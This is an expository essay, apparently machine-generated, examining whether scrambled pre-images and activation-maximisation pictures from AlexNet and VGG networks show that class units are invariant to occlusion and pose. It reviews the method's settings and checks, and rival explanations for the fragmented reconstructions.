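# Are high-level visual units invariant to occlusion and pose? The evidence from fragmented reconstructions and repeated random starts

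## What invariance means for a unit, and what a pre-image is

A convolutional neural network turns an image into a list of numbers. In a network trained to classify photographs, each number is the score for one kind of object, such as a goose or a tree frog, out of perhaps a thousand kinds. To find out what a score depends on, researchers often use a method called activation maximisation, which produces odd-looking pictures. It starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the chosen score.

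Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, made such pictures for AlexNet, VGG-M and VGG-VD-16, three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In the pictures for black swan, goose and tree frog, parts of the animal, and sometimes more than one animal, are easy to pick out, but the pieces are in no sensible order. Mahendran and Vedaldi called the results "fragmented and scrambled" and took them to indicate that the networks' representations are "highly invariant to occlusions and pose changes".

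The paper draws that inference in half a sentence. It is a natural inference, because if a jumble of goose parts scores as a goose, the score presumably doesn't depend much on the goose's pose or on whether all of it is visible. But "representation", "invariant", "occlusion" and "pose" each have more than one meaning, and the inference is much safer on some of those meanings than on others.

### Layers, units and codes

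The network receives a colour image as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel. The first layer has a set of filters, which are small tables of weights. The network lays each filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight and records the sum of the products, then moves the filter along and repeats. AlexNet's first filters cover 11 by 11 pixels and move 4 pixels at a time. A step called ReLU changes negative sums to zero, and after some layers a step called max-pooling shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The next layer applies its own filters to the resulting grid, so a single output depends on a wider patch of the original image with each layer. In AlexNet, this patch is 11 pixels across at the first layer, 163 at the fifth, and the whole image in the last three, "fully connected" layers. Training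 on many labelled photographs adjusts the weights until the right class tends to get the highest score.

A unit is one component of a layer, and for each image it outputs a single number. In a convolutional layer that means one filter at one position; the same filter at all positions makes up a channel. The full list of a layer's outputs for an image is that layer's code for the image. AlexNet's sixth and seventh layers give codes of 4,096 numbers, and its eighth and last gives 1,000, one for each class. The units of that last layer are the class units. (A final step, softmax, turns their scores into probabilities. The value of a class unit is the raw score before that step.)

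### Invariance needs a range, and it needs selectivity

Write *f*(*x*) for a unit's output on an image *x*, and *Tx* for the same image after some change *T*, say a rotation by ten degrees. The unit is invariant to a family of such changes if

$$f(Tx) \approx f(x)$$

for every *T* in a stated range. The range matters because hardly any unit tolerates everything. A unit may hold steady under rotations of up to 15 degrees and go silent at 90, and to call it "rotation invariant" without a number would be close to meaningless. Some neuroscientists avoid the word for this reason: *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing* uses "tolerant", because tolerance comes in degrees and "invariant" sounds like yes or no.

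The ≈ sign also needs a numerical threshold. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, remark that networks almost never achieve invariance exactly. They counted a group of channels as invariant if treating it that way made the network's classification no more than 5% worse.

Even with both numbers specified, a useless unit can meet the definition. A unit that outputs 5 for every image satisfies *f*(*Tx*) = *f*(*x*) for all *T* but carries no information. People want an invariant unit to respond strongly to its preferred content, to keep doing so when that content moves or turns, and to be selective, meaning that it responds weakly to everything else.

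Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, built both requirements into one score. They set a threshold for each unit so that it "fires" on about 1% of random inputs. Then they took the inputs that excited the unit most, applied small changes to them, and counted how often the unit still fired. The score is

$$S = \frac{L}{G}$$

where *L* is the firing rate on the changed versions and *G* the firing rate on random inputs. For a unit that fires on 1% of random inputs and on every changed version, the score is 1/0.01 = 100. The constant unit fires always, so *L* and *G* are both 1 and it scores 1. The best single-layer network in one of their comparisons averaged 32.41, which means that its units still fired on roughly a third of the changed inputs. Those changes were small ones. The inputs came from video at sixty frames a second, and the changed versions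 lay at most five frames away.

This kind of test starts with an input known to excite the unit, applies a change chosen in advance, and measures the response. Activation maximisation instead starts from noise, with no change specified in advance.

### One unit or the whole code

A layer can also deal with a change by altering its code in a predictable way. Lenc and Vedaldi write this as

$$\phi(gx) \approx M_g\,\phi(x)$$

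where φ(*x*) is the code, *g* the change to the image and *M<sub>g</sub>* a fixed rule, the same for all images, that converts the old code into the new one. This property is equivariance. Invariance is the special case in which *M<sub>g</sub>* leaves the code alone. They add that the rule ought to be simple, for instance linear, and there is a good reason to insist on it: if the code retained everything in the image, some rule would always exist (recover the image, change it, encode it again), and the definition would exclude nothing.

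Convolution is equivariant to shifts almost by construction. If the goose moves to the right, its pattern of responses moves to the right across the grid, apart from effects at the edges and from the coarseness of the grid. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) points out that pooling does not guarantee that this equivariance becomes invariance, contrary to a common claim.

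The difference between a unit and a code matters a lot for the 2016 inference. If a whole code is invariant to some change, then so is every unit in it, and so is anything that later layers compute from it. The reverse fails. A class unit can ignore a change that the code beneath it records in detail. In AlexNet a class unit's output is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in the seventh layer's code, plus a constant:

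$$f(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

Changing *h* in a direction perpendicular to *w* does not change the sum, and because *h* has 4,096 dimensions, there are 4,095 independent such directions. The seventh layer could therefore hold fairly detailed information about which way the goose is facing without any of it affecting the goose score.

Something like this does happen in a lower layer. Lenc and Vedaldi trained a predictor to read the rotation of a cat's head from the code of AlexNet's fifth layer. On randomly rotated photographs, it was off by 17.4 degrees on average, against 86.9 degrees for a baseline that guessed the same angle every time. By the 5% criterion, 255 of that layer's 256 channels were invariant to a left-right flip, but only 56 to a quarter turn. These results don't settle what the class units do, but they do mean that "the representation is invariant to pose" and "the goose unit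 is invariant to pose" are separate claims. The scrambled pictures came from a search on single class units, while Mahendran and Vedaldi stated their conclusion about "the representations".

### What "invariant to occlusion" can mean

Occlusion is what happens when a fence post stands in front of the goose. There are three quite different properties that someone might have in mind in calling a unit invariant to it:

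- Hiding: the response survives when something covers a part of the object.
- Sufficiency: one part alone, with the rest of the object missing, is enough for the full response.
- Arrangement: the response stays the same when the parts are all there but in the wrong places.

Different meanings of invariance are easy to confuse, so three toy units may help. Suppose a bird consists of a head, a neck, a body and feet. The counting unit adds one point for each bird part anywhere in the image. The any-part unit outputs 4 if the image contains at least one part. The template unit outputs 4 if at least three parts are in their proper places relative to one another, and 0 otherwise.

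| Toy unit | Whole bird | Feet hidden | Head alone | Parts scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Any-part | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Template | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Most people would call the template unit robust to occlusion, because its response doesn't change when the fence post covers the feet. But it would never respond to a scrambled picture. The counting unit responds as strongly to a scrambled bird as to a whole one, but it loses a quarter of its response for each part the fence post covers. So a unit can be invariant to how parts are arranged without being at all invariant to occlusion.

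If a scrambled picture strongly excites a real class unit, that is decent evidence that the unit is not a strict template. It does not distinguish a counting unit from an any-part unit, because both respond fully to a scrambled bird. A fragmented reconstruction also usually contains many parts, so it is weak evidence about what happens when parts are missing. At most, it directly supports some degree of insensitivity to arrangement. Testing the effect of hiding parts, or whether some parts are sufficient on their own, requires images that show less of the object.

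### Kinds of pose, kinds of style

"Pose" also covers several variables: the object's position in the frame, its scale, its rotation within the image plane, the three-dimensional viewpoint (the goose from the side, front or above) and its articulation, meaning how its movable parts are positioned relative to one another (neck stretched or folded, wings open or shut).

Invariance to one kind of change does not guarantee invariance to another. *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons* studied neurons in a part of the monkey's visual cortex that is critical for recognising objects. Invariance to size and position developed earlier in the neurons' response than invariance to rotation and viewpoint. Deep networks showed a similar order, which the study attributes to some invariances being harder to compute than others.

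The transformations grouped under pose also differ in whether they can be computed from a photograph. Shifting, scaling and rotating in the plane are operations on pixels, so *T* can be applied to any photograph. A change of viewpoint can't be computed this way, because when the goose turns to face the camera, surfaces come into view that the first photograph did not contain. Articulation has the same problem. Goodfellow and colleagues handled viewpoint by filming the change and using a later frame of the video as the transformed image. Claims about viewpoint therefore rely on video, 3D models or photographs from several angles, and they are harder to check than claims about position.

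Style is everything about an object's appearance except its geometry: its colour, its surface texture, and the manner of rendering (photograph, pencil drawing, cartoon). Mahendran and Vedaldi describe the differences between pictures made from different random starts as a mix of geometric and style changes. One unit, for example, gave four variants of a vehicle's wheel. When two pictures differ in tread, colour and angle at once, it is hard to attribute the difference to pose in particular.

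### Equivalence sets and pre-images

The equivalence set of an image *x*, for a unit *f*, is the set of all images that give the unit nearly the same value:

$$E_f(x) = \{x' : f(x') \approx f(x)\}$$

A pre-image can also be defined for a whole code rather than a single unit, which changes the size of the set. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) distinguish the images that share a layer's code with *x*, those that share all its class scores, and those that get the same class label. Each set contains the one before it, because images with the same code have the same scores, and images with the same scores get the same label.

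Sets of pre-images are large because ReLU turns every negative sum into zero and subsampling discards values, so different images end up with the same values in later layers. We would also expect large sets because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, while the network outputs only 1,000 class scores.

A function *f* is invariant to a range of changes if *Tx* belongs to *E<sub>f</sub>*(*x*) for every change *T* in that range. Invariance therefore depends on which images the set contains, and an enormous set can still leave out the goose seen from the front. The set can also include images that no turning or covering of a goose would produce. For example, Jacobsen and colleagues made images that look like one photograph but have all 1,000 class scores of another. A large equivalence set, even one shown to contain strange images, is not by itself evidence of invariance to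 pose.

A pre-image is an image found by search whose representation has some required property. Mathematicians use the word for the entire set of inputs that lead to a given output, but this section follows Mahendran and Vedaldi in using it for a single image and calls the entire set the "equivalence set". In inversion, the search looks for an image whose code matches that of a given reference image, so each success is an approximate member of the reference image's equivalence set. Activation maximisation has no reference image and instead searches for an image that excites a chosen unit. Repeated runs sample the set of images with *f*(*x*) ≥ *c*, where *c* is the level the search reached. Two results belong to the same equivalence set only if they end at about the same value of *f*.

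Mahendran and Vedaldi also wanted their pre-images to look natural, reasoning that networks are used on photographs and that their behaviour on other inputs is of less interest. They added a penalty that favours smooth images with pixel values in a normal range. In work on verifying networks, *PREMAP* (2024) defines a stricter "restricted preimage", which includes only inputs from a stated region. A smoothness penalty, by contrast, does not define exactly which images are eligible.

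For a network built from ReLUs, one can in principle compute the whole set of images that give a chosen output instead of searching for examples. If we fix which ReLUs pass their input on and which output zero, the network is a linear function plus a constant, and the images that give the chosen output form a region with flat sides. The full set is the union of these regions over all the on-off patterns. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) describes this computation and notes that the pre-image of even a single output value is a union of unbounded regions. But *n* ReLUs allow up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> patterns, and *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2022) states that its exact method takes exponential time and is impractical for large networks.

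Approximation works for larger problems, though still small ones. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) encloses the pre-image from inside and outside with flat-sided shapes. Its image experiments used small networks and images of 32 by 32 pixels, and let only a patch of between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels vary. The largest patch has 108 free numbers, compared with about 150,000 for a scrambled goose image.

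The remaining option is sampling. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) proposed collecting many reconstructions to characterise the set of images that a representation maps to the same code. Each reconstruction belongs to this set, at least approximately. But the collection is a biased sample, because every search moves in small steps from its random starting image and the penalty pulls all the searches in the same direction. If four runs all end in a goose in profile, a front view of the goose may still be in the set, because nothing steered the searches towards it.

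## Images reconstructed from random starts

Mahendran and Vedaldi presented the first version of their search at a computer vision conference in 2015 and used it only for inversion. The extended version, published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in May 2016, added activation maximisation, including the scrambled geese and the remark about occlusion and pose. The networks are now old, since AlexNet dates from 2012 and the two VGG networks from 2014, but how much the pictures can prove still depends on the details of these particular searches.

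### What the search minimises

The search looks for the image *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; R_\alpha(x) + R_{TV}(x) + C\,\ell(x)$$

The first two terms are penalties on the image and make up the natural-image prior. Only the loss ℓ depends on the network, and the constant *C* sets the weight of the loss relative to the penalties.

The choice of loss determines the type of pre-image. For inversion, the loss is the squared distance between the picture's code and the code of the reference photograph *x*<sub>0</sub>, divided by the squared length of the reference code:

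$$\ell(x) = \frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_0)\|^2}{\|\phi(x_0)\|^2}$$

A perfect match gives 0, and a picture whose code is all zeros gives 1. For activation maximisation, the loss is the unit's output with a minus sign, so that lowering the loss raises the output:

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{f(x)}{Z}$$

*Z* adjusts for the very different ranges of units in different networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi computed it from a unit's highest value on ImageNet's validation photographs and the size of the image patch the unit depends on.

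The first penalty keeps colours within a normal range:

$$R_\alpha(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \left(\frac{\|x_p\|}{80}\right)^{6}$$

Here *p* runs over the *N* pixels, and ‖*x<sub>p</sub>*‖ measures how far a pixel's colour is from the average colour. A pixel at distance 80 contributes 1 to the sum, a pixel at 40 contributes 1/64, and a pixel at 160, the maximum the search allows, contributes 64. This keeps the contrast moderate. In a network like VGG-VD-16, which has no layers that normalise signal strength, activation maximisation could otherwise raise the unit's output just by increasing the contrast, without adding any content. The hard limit at 160 was not enough by itself, because pixels then tended to saturate.

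The second penalty, total variation, compares each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below:

$$R_{TV}(x) = \frac{1}{N V^2}\sum_p \left[(x_{\text{right}}-x_p)^2 + (x_{\text{below}}-x_p)^2\right]$$

*V* is a typical size for such differences, about 12. Squaring the differences penalises a sudden jump more than a gradual transition. If the brightness rises by 10 levels between two places, a single jump adds 10² = 100 to the penalty (leaving out the constant in front), while ten steps of one level add 10 × 1² = 10. The textbook version of total variation adds up the differences without squaring them, so the penalty is 10 either way. When Mahendran and Vedaldi tried that version, isolated spikes appeared in the pictures. They chose squaring, which removes the spikes but blurs the edges.

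Both penalties are local. The first depends on individual pixels and the second on adjacent pixels, so cutting up a goose and rearranging the pieces affects them only through the extra edges along the cuts. Both also increase with contrast anywhere in the image, so the search tends to fade out any region that doesn't help reduce the loss. When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted only the central 5 by 5 patch of a layer's code, the parts of the image that did not feed into that patch faded away.

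Mahendran and Vedaldi scaled the penalties so that each comes to about 1 for a reasonable picture. An invented example shows the effect of *C*. Suppose a photograph has two penalties of 1 and matches the code perfectly, while a smoother picture has penalties totalling 0.5 and a loss of 0.2. At *C* = 300, the photograph's sum is 2 and the smoother picture's is 0.5 + 300 × 0.2 = 60.5. At *C* = 1, the photograph's sum is still 2, but the smoother picture's is 0.7. With *C* that low, the picture with the lowest sum can be a soft, low-contrast one that matches the code only roughly, and the prior strongly affects how it looks.

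The inversion experiments used *C* = 300 in the earlier layers, 100 and then 20 in the later convolutional layers, and 1 in the fully connected layers. The activation maximisation experiments used *C* = 1 throughout.

### Noise, jitter and 300 steps

Every search begins with an image of independent random pixels, so in inversion the code is the search's only source of information about the photograph. Mahendran's doctoral thesis, *Self-Supervised Learning Using Motion and Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), gives the rest of the procedure in nine lines of pseudocode. At each step, backpropagation (the algorithm used to train networks) computes how much a slight increase in each pixel value would change the sum. The search then moves every value a little in the direction that lowers the sum and returns any out-of-range value to the allowed range.

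To improve the search, each step carries over part of the recent movement, so the search keeps moving in the same direction when successive steps agree. Steps are also smaller for pixel values whose recent gradients have been large. The initial step size is a hundredth of the step that would turn a uniform image at the typical colour distance of 80 into average grey if the range penalty were the only term. The search stops after 300 steps, except in inversion, which runs for another 50 at a tenth of the step size. These extra steps improve the match slightly but don't visibly change the picture. The search took a few minutes for a deep layer on an ordinary processor of the time.

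Mahendran and Vedaldi also used jitter, which they borrowed from Google's "inceptionism" pictures of 2015. Before each step, the search shifts the image by a random number of pixels horizontally and vertically. The range of shifts depends on the layer's stride, the distance in pixels between the image patches of two neighbouring units. In the fully connected layers, the stride is 32 and the shifts go up to 7 pixels. Jitter compensates for the coarse sampling in the network's early layers. For AlexNet's tree frog unit, it produced larger and crisper structures.

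Jitter also makes the search favour images whose loss stays low under small shifts. The image can shift by 0 to 7 pixels horizontally and vertically, and the search minimises the average loss over all 64 possible positions. A little of the apparent tolerance to position therefore comes from the procedure, but 7 pixels in an image more than 220 pixels wide is far too small a shift to explain parts scattered across the whole picture.

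The search moves in small steps, so it can only reach images that lie on a more or less downhill path from its starting point. Mahendran and Vedaldi expected different starts to give different pictures partly because the optimisation is local, but "more fundamentally" because representations should be invariant to irrelevant differences between images. The pictures are evidence of invariance only to the extent that these two causes can be separated.

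### What inversion recovered from each layer

In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi reported how closely the searches matched the codes of 100 validation photographs in AlexNet. The error there is the distance between the reconstruction's code and the target code, as a percentage of the average distance between the codes of two different photographs. They repeated the searches with the smoothness penalty at three strengths:

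| AlexNet layer | Weak prior | 10 times stronger | 100 times stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| Third convolutional | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| Fifth convolutional | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% |
| Sixth (fully connected) | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% |
| Seventh (fully connected) | 12.8% | 15.4% | 17.1% |
| Eighth (class scores) | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

A strong prior ruins the match in the first layer but does much less harm in the deep ones, which is why it was practical to use one there. The table also shows that the error is a poor guide to how closely an image resembles the photograph. The class scores were the easiest code to match, yet the images that matched them looked far less like the photograph than those from the first layer did. The class scores are only 1,000 numbers, so a great many images can match them.

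In all three networks, reconstructions from the first few layers matched the photograph almost exactly. Those from the later convolutional layers were increasingly fuzzy but still preserved details of the individual animal. At the fully connected layers, the reconstruction became a composition of parts similar but not identical to those in the original. Mahendran and Vedaldi could still recognise some details of the particular photograph in reconstructions from the last layer, which surprised them because its 1,000 outputs are supposed to be only class scores.

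VGG-M produced sharper images than AlexNet. VGG-VD-16 has more layers and lost detail more gradually across them. Reconstructions of a fox from its fifth convolutional block preserved the nose and eyes more accurately than those from VGG-M's fifth layer. Reconstructions from VGG-VD-16's deep layers also tended to look zoomed in.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's evidence about invariance came from reconstructing the same images repeatedly from random starts. They took three images (a spoonbill, a monkey and a piece of abstract art) and made four reconstructions of each from three layers of VGG-VD-16. The spoonbills from conv5_2, the second convolution in the network's fifth block, differed slightly in pose, mainly in the position of the legs. Reconstructions of the spoonbill and the monkey from fc7, the second fully connected layer, showed several copies of the animal or its parts at different places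 and sizes. The monkey's eye was about 20% larger than in the original. Mahendran and Vedaldi had already found much the same in AlexNet, where reconstructions of a flamingo picture from the seventh and eighth layers contained multiple flamingos and flamingo parts.

The abstract picture is in some ways more instructive, because the training photographs contain nothing like it. Its reconstructions kept the overall texture, but the corners were in different places, the edges differed in number and direction, and the patches had different colours. At fc7 the patches were about 70% larger than in the original. The deep code seems to record which local patterns are present, but only roughly where they are and how big they are, whatever the picture shows. For a picture of a bird, this could be described as invariance to pose, but the abstract picture contains no animal to recognise in different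 poses. A description closer to texture would fit both pictures.

A few partial controls help separate the network's contribution to these reconstructions from the procedure's. Many of the reconstructions contained large green areas, and Mahendran and Vedaldi argued that the prior could not be responsible, because it treats all colour channels alike. The green remained when they weakened the prior. It also appeared in reconstructions of ten other images that had no green patches, and in reconstructions from a network trained on photographs of places. These were good tests of a suspicious feature, and it would have been interesting to see the same done for the repeated parts.

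Mahendran compared trained networks with one whose weights were still random. The random network's pre-images had no visible structure, so recognisable parts such as beaks and legs must come from what a trained network has learned, because the search and the prior don't produce them alone. The comparison doesn't settle where the layout of the parts comes from, because the random network's pre-images had no parts to arrange.

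With a weak prior, the searches still matched the deep codes very accurately, but Mahendran and Vedaldi saw "barely any resemblance to a natural image" in the pictures. Animal fragments and near-noise can therefore both belong, approximately, to the equivalence set of the same photograph, and the strength of the prior determined which one the search returned.

### What activation maximisation produced

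The scrambled class pictures showed two similar birds, a tree frog and an inanimate object, and they differed between the three networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that VGG-M again gave sharper pictures than AlexNet. The colours from VGG-VD-16 looked washed out, which they attributed to the missing normalisation layers. Its objects were much larger than in the other two networks, so the birds' plumage and the frog's rough skin became visible. Mahendran and Vedaldi draw one conclusion about occlusion and pose for all three networks, although the same search produced visibly different compositions in each.

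For a few units, the search was also run from four random starts, which produced the four variants of a vehicle's wheel and, more generally, the mixture of geometric and style variation. The stated purpose was to probe invariance, by analogy with the repeated inversions. The analogy is loose. The four spoonbills were all reconstructed to match the code of one photograph, so one can measure how far each of them misses it. The four wheels have no such target, since each search only increased the same unit's activation.

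Another experiment in the same paper bears on whether starting from noise causes the repetition. Mahendran and Vedaldi call it caricaturization. The search starts from a photograph instead, and the loss rewards further excitation of the units that the photograph already excites. When they applied this to a picture of a red fox, the fully connected layers of VGG-M gave a mixture of fox heads, including several new ones in the background.

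The photograph already contained a fox, and the search still added heads, so repeated parts can appear without a random start. The most likely reason is that extra heads raised the response further. If so, the response isn't invariant in the sense of *f*(*Tx*) ≈ *f*(*x*). It grows when parts are added, more like the counting unit in the earlier toy examples. The fragments also have other possible explanations, some involving the optimiser.

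### The checks against bad optima

Mahendran and Vedaldi recognized the main risk, which is that a local search can get stuck. The variety of its results would then reflect where it got stuck rather than what the network ignores. They ran two checks relevant to this risk, both for inversion on AlexNet.

In the first, they inverted each of 24 photographs from 24 different starts. The standard deviation of the 24 reconstruction errors for each photograph, averaged over the photographs, was about 0.02 or less for every value of *C* except *C* = 1. If some runs had got stuck at poor solutions, their noticeably larger errors should have increased this spread. So where the check applies, the pictures from different starts match the code about equally well, and one can't dismiss the odd ones as failed runs.

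The second check was whether the network assigned the reconstruction to the same class as the original photograph. It always would if the reconstruction were perfect. With a suitable *C* for each layer, it did so more than 80% of the time in most cases. Mahendran and Vedaldi relied on this check for the deepest layers, which the first check didn't cover.

Matching labels is a much weaker requirement than matching codes, as Jacobsen and colleagues show with their nested sets. A rate of just over 80% also means that nearly one reconstruction in five may change class.

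In the 2016 experiments, the error in matching the target code stays between 10% and 20% if *C* is large enough, even in the deepest layers. By Mahendran and Vedaldi's formula, this error is the inversion loss, a ratio of squared lengths, so its square root gives the relative distance between the codes. A loss of 0.10 means that the reconstruction's code lies at a distance from the target equal to 32% of the target's length, and a loss of 0.20 means 45%. Calling the codes "equivalent" therefore overstates how closely they match. The error is also a total over the whole code, which is a further problem for a claim about class units. In the last layer, the same total could come from small mismatches across all 1,000 scores or from a mismatch mostly in the one score that matters.

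Mahendran and Vedaldi used a small study with people to settle how strong the prior should be. They had first compared the sharpness of edges in the reconstructions with that in real photographs, but for the deepest layers this hardly distinguished one value of *C* from another. In the study, thirteen participants who did not know this line of research saw pairs of reconstructions of the same photograph from the same layer of AlexNet. The two reconstructions differed in the strength of the prior, which was either absent, weak (*C* = 100) or strong (*C* = 1). Participants chose the one "whose content is more easily understood". Some prior always beat none, and for very deep layers a strong prior was highly desirable. Participants did not have to name the animal or judge whether its parts were in the right places. Researchers later tested directly whether people recognise what such images show.

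### Why the checks do not reach the claim

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the deepest layers, where the repeated parts appear, at *C* = 1, the one setting they had to exclude when they called the errors very similar. The slightly different legs at conv5_2 are fairly good evidence that the code at that depth tolerates small changes of articulation, because they came from searches at *C* = 20, a setting that passed the check. However, the check was on AlexNet and the legs were in VGG-VD-16. Only the label check, also on AlexNet, supports the several copies at fc7.

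Running the deep layers at a higher *C* would not easily fix this. When the prior is weak enough, the match is good, but the picture hardly looks natural and has no pose to examine. A strong prior produces recognisable parts, but it has helped to choose them, and the runs may no longer match the code equally well. Choosing legible pictures was reasonable for a visualisation method, but it makes the results less suitable as a test of invariance.

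Even if every layer had passed, equal errors would show only that the finished runs are comparable with one another, not that they have reached every kind of image in the equivalence set. For inversion, the reference photograph belongs to that set because it matches its own code perfectly, yet the searches from fc7 returned several copies of the spoonbill or its parts instead of the bird as photographed. The prior may be partly responsible, since at *C* = 1 the photograph need not minimize the combined objective. Whatever the cause, random starts missed the most natural member of the set, so they could easily miss a front view or a half-hidden bird as well. Later researchers addressed this by explicitly rewarding differences between the results.

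Loose matching and incomplete sampling can bias estimates of invariance in opposite directions, and the two errors won't necessarily cancel. Loose matching can make a code look more invariant than it is, because the method counts images as equivalent even when the code distinguishes them. The code can also look less invariant than it is if the sampling misses variants that would produce a matching code.

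The evidence is weaker for activation maximisation, on which the claim about occlusion and pose rests. Mahendran and Vedaldi write in their summary that they assessed the method's robustness quantitatively "in the case of the inversion problem". They report no comparable check for activation maximisation. They neither report how much a unit's output varies across different starts nor compare its output for an optimised picture with its output for real photographs.

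They could have made a simple version of that comparison, because they had already found each unit's highest output on the validation photographs to compute *Z*. Suppose the best photograph of a goose scores 30. If the scrambled picture also scores about 30, the unit responds as strongly to it as to a real bird and can fairly be called insensitive to arrangement, at least for that picture. If the scrambled picture scores only 8, the search stopped at an image that activates the unit weakly, and the unit may depend heavily on how the parts fit together. If it scores 90, the repeated parts activate the unit much more than a real goose does, so the picture shows what increases the response, not what leaves it unchanged. Without the scores, the fragmented pictures are compatible with all three cases.

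## Why the reconstructions come out in fragments

The remark about occlusion and pose by Mahendran and Vedaldi compresses an argument with several steps. For the goose unit it runs:

1. A search for images that excite the unit returns scattered goose parts.
2. These pictures excite the unit strongly.
3. So the unit doesn't need a whole goose in a natural pose to respond strongly.
4. So the response stays about the same when something hides part of a goose, or when the goose changes its pose.

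The argument also relies on an unstated assumption, which is that the search would have found a proper layout if layout mattered to the unit. The rival explanations attack different parts of this chain:

| Part of the argument | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| The pictures excite the unit strongly | The search stopped at a poor solution, and a real goose scores much higher |
| The search would have found a whole goose if layout mattered | Each step builds up many parts at once, different regions drift towards different views, and the prior doesn't favour whole objects |
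| A strong response without a whole goose means the same response to a hidden or turned goose | Extra copies of some parts make up for the parts that are missing |

The extra copies are the most serious problem because they can invalidate the argument even when the search works perfectly and the picture scores very high.

### How one search draws many heads

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, explained the repetition by examining a single step of the search. Suppose the picture contains a faint ostrich head on the left and, on the right, a smudge that slightly resembles one. Strengthening the head raises the ostrich score, and so does turning the smudge into a second head. The gradient combines both changes, so the search makes both. After a few hundred steps, smudges in the original noise have become additional heads.

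They didn't test their explanation in isolation, but some of their other results fit it. When they started the ostrich search from photographs of ostriches, it redrew the birds and ended with more than one, just as the caricature of a fox gained extra fox heads. A search for the fishing reel unit that began with a fish on grass added more fish and no reels. Photographs of fishing reels often include the catch, so fish presumably raise the reel score. A picture full of fish is therefore some evidence of what raises the score, but very little evidence of which poses of a reel the unit tolerates.

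Nguyen and colleagues also suspected that different regions of a picture develop towards different facets, meaning distinct kinds of image that excite the same unit. For example, ImageNet's photographs of bell peppers show red and green peppers, whole and cut open, alone and in groups. Starting from random noise doesn't bias the picture towards any of these, so one corner might become part of a red pepper while another becomes a slice of a green one.

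To test how the starting image affects the result, they blended two photographs of different kinds in varying proportions and ran a search from each blend. The results often resembled one kind or the other rather than a mixture. Starting with some structure across the whole image therefore seems to be enough to make its regions consistent with each other. This fits the idea that regions develop inconsistently when the search starts from noise, but it is only indirect evidence.

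If drift is the cause, the original reading is partly right. A unit for convertibles that responds to both front and rear views does tolerate some change of viewpoint, and Nguyen and colleagues found both views when they clustered training photographs. But the search would still cause the jumble of views within one picture.

### Blur first, sharpen the middle later

If the repetition comes from the way the search proceeds, a different search on the same network should reduce it. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on a network closely related to AlexNet. In preliminary runs, they had noticed that very heavy smoothing produced a blurry picture of a single, centred object. They based a procedure on this observation, called center-biased regularization.

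The procedure has five phases. The first three take 150 steps each. Over these phases, the smoothing goes from very heavy to much lighter, the step size falls from 11 to 6 to 1, and the picture grows from 227 to 272 to 327 pixels across. The network's input is only a 227-pixel window, which the procedure keeps near the centre. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the step size so that the search would keep working on the object from the first phase and not start new copies. The last two phases use only the central 127 by 127 pixels of each gradient. The fourth sharpens the middle of the picture for 30 steps. The fifth lets the window move anywhere for 10 steps, so that the edges don't look much blurrier than the centre.

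For the milk can unit, this procedure produced one milk can. In general, the pictures contained far fewer duplicate fragments than those Nguyen and colleagues made on the same network with their own version of Mahendran and Vedaldi's method. They warn that the procedure doesn't guarantee a single object, and they found that jitter doesn't reduce the repetition.

The scattered cans and the single can came from the same unit with the same weights, so the unit alone can't determine the layout of a reconstruction. This is good evidence that the scatter doesn't directly show what the unit tolerates, but it isn't evidence that the unit requires a whole object or even responds more strongly to one. The procedure limits changes in the places where copies would form, and a unit that merely counted milk-can parts would also produce one can if the search had room for only one. Nguyen and colleagues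 compared the pictures by eye and did not report whether the single can excited the unit as strongly as the scattered cans did.

The preliminary observation is in one respect more interesting than the finished method, because heavy smoothing produced a single object before any restriction to the centre was added. One plausible reason is that the blur removes small parts and only one large object fits in the frame.

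Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-In Inversion*, later saw a similar effect with a different schedule. Their method, centring, starts by changing only a small patch in the middle of the image, then repeatedly enlarges the patch by adding fresh noise around it. They demonstrated it on a robust network, one trained on adversarially perturbed images so that small perturbations change its output less. When they generated an image of a Border Terrier, centring kept the recognisable content coherent, whereas without it the content scattered to the edges. They combined centring with a gradual increase in resolution and applied the same settings to dozens of networks, including transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how to combine information between them. The images varied in quality, but their contents were recognisable and sensibly placed.

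Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the scattered fragments to the networks' shift invariance. If a terrier's eye excites the unit wherever it appears, nothing makes the reconstruction place the eye near the rest of the face. This explanation implies that the network is invariant to position, but the unit may still not respond to an eye that is upside down or half hidden.

### Two invented units

An invented example shows why the copies matter. Unit A is a weighted version of the earlier counting unit, with 8 points for a head, 4 for a neck and 6 for a body. Unit B computes the same sum but caps its output at 10.

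| Image | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bird | 18 | 10 |
| Body hidden | 12 | 10 |
| Neck hidden | 14 | 10 |
| Head hidden | 10 | 10 |
| Head alone | 8 | 8 |
| All parts present but shuffled | 18 | 10 |
| Nine heads | 72 | 10 |

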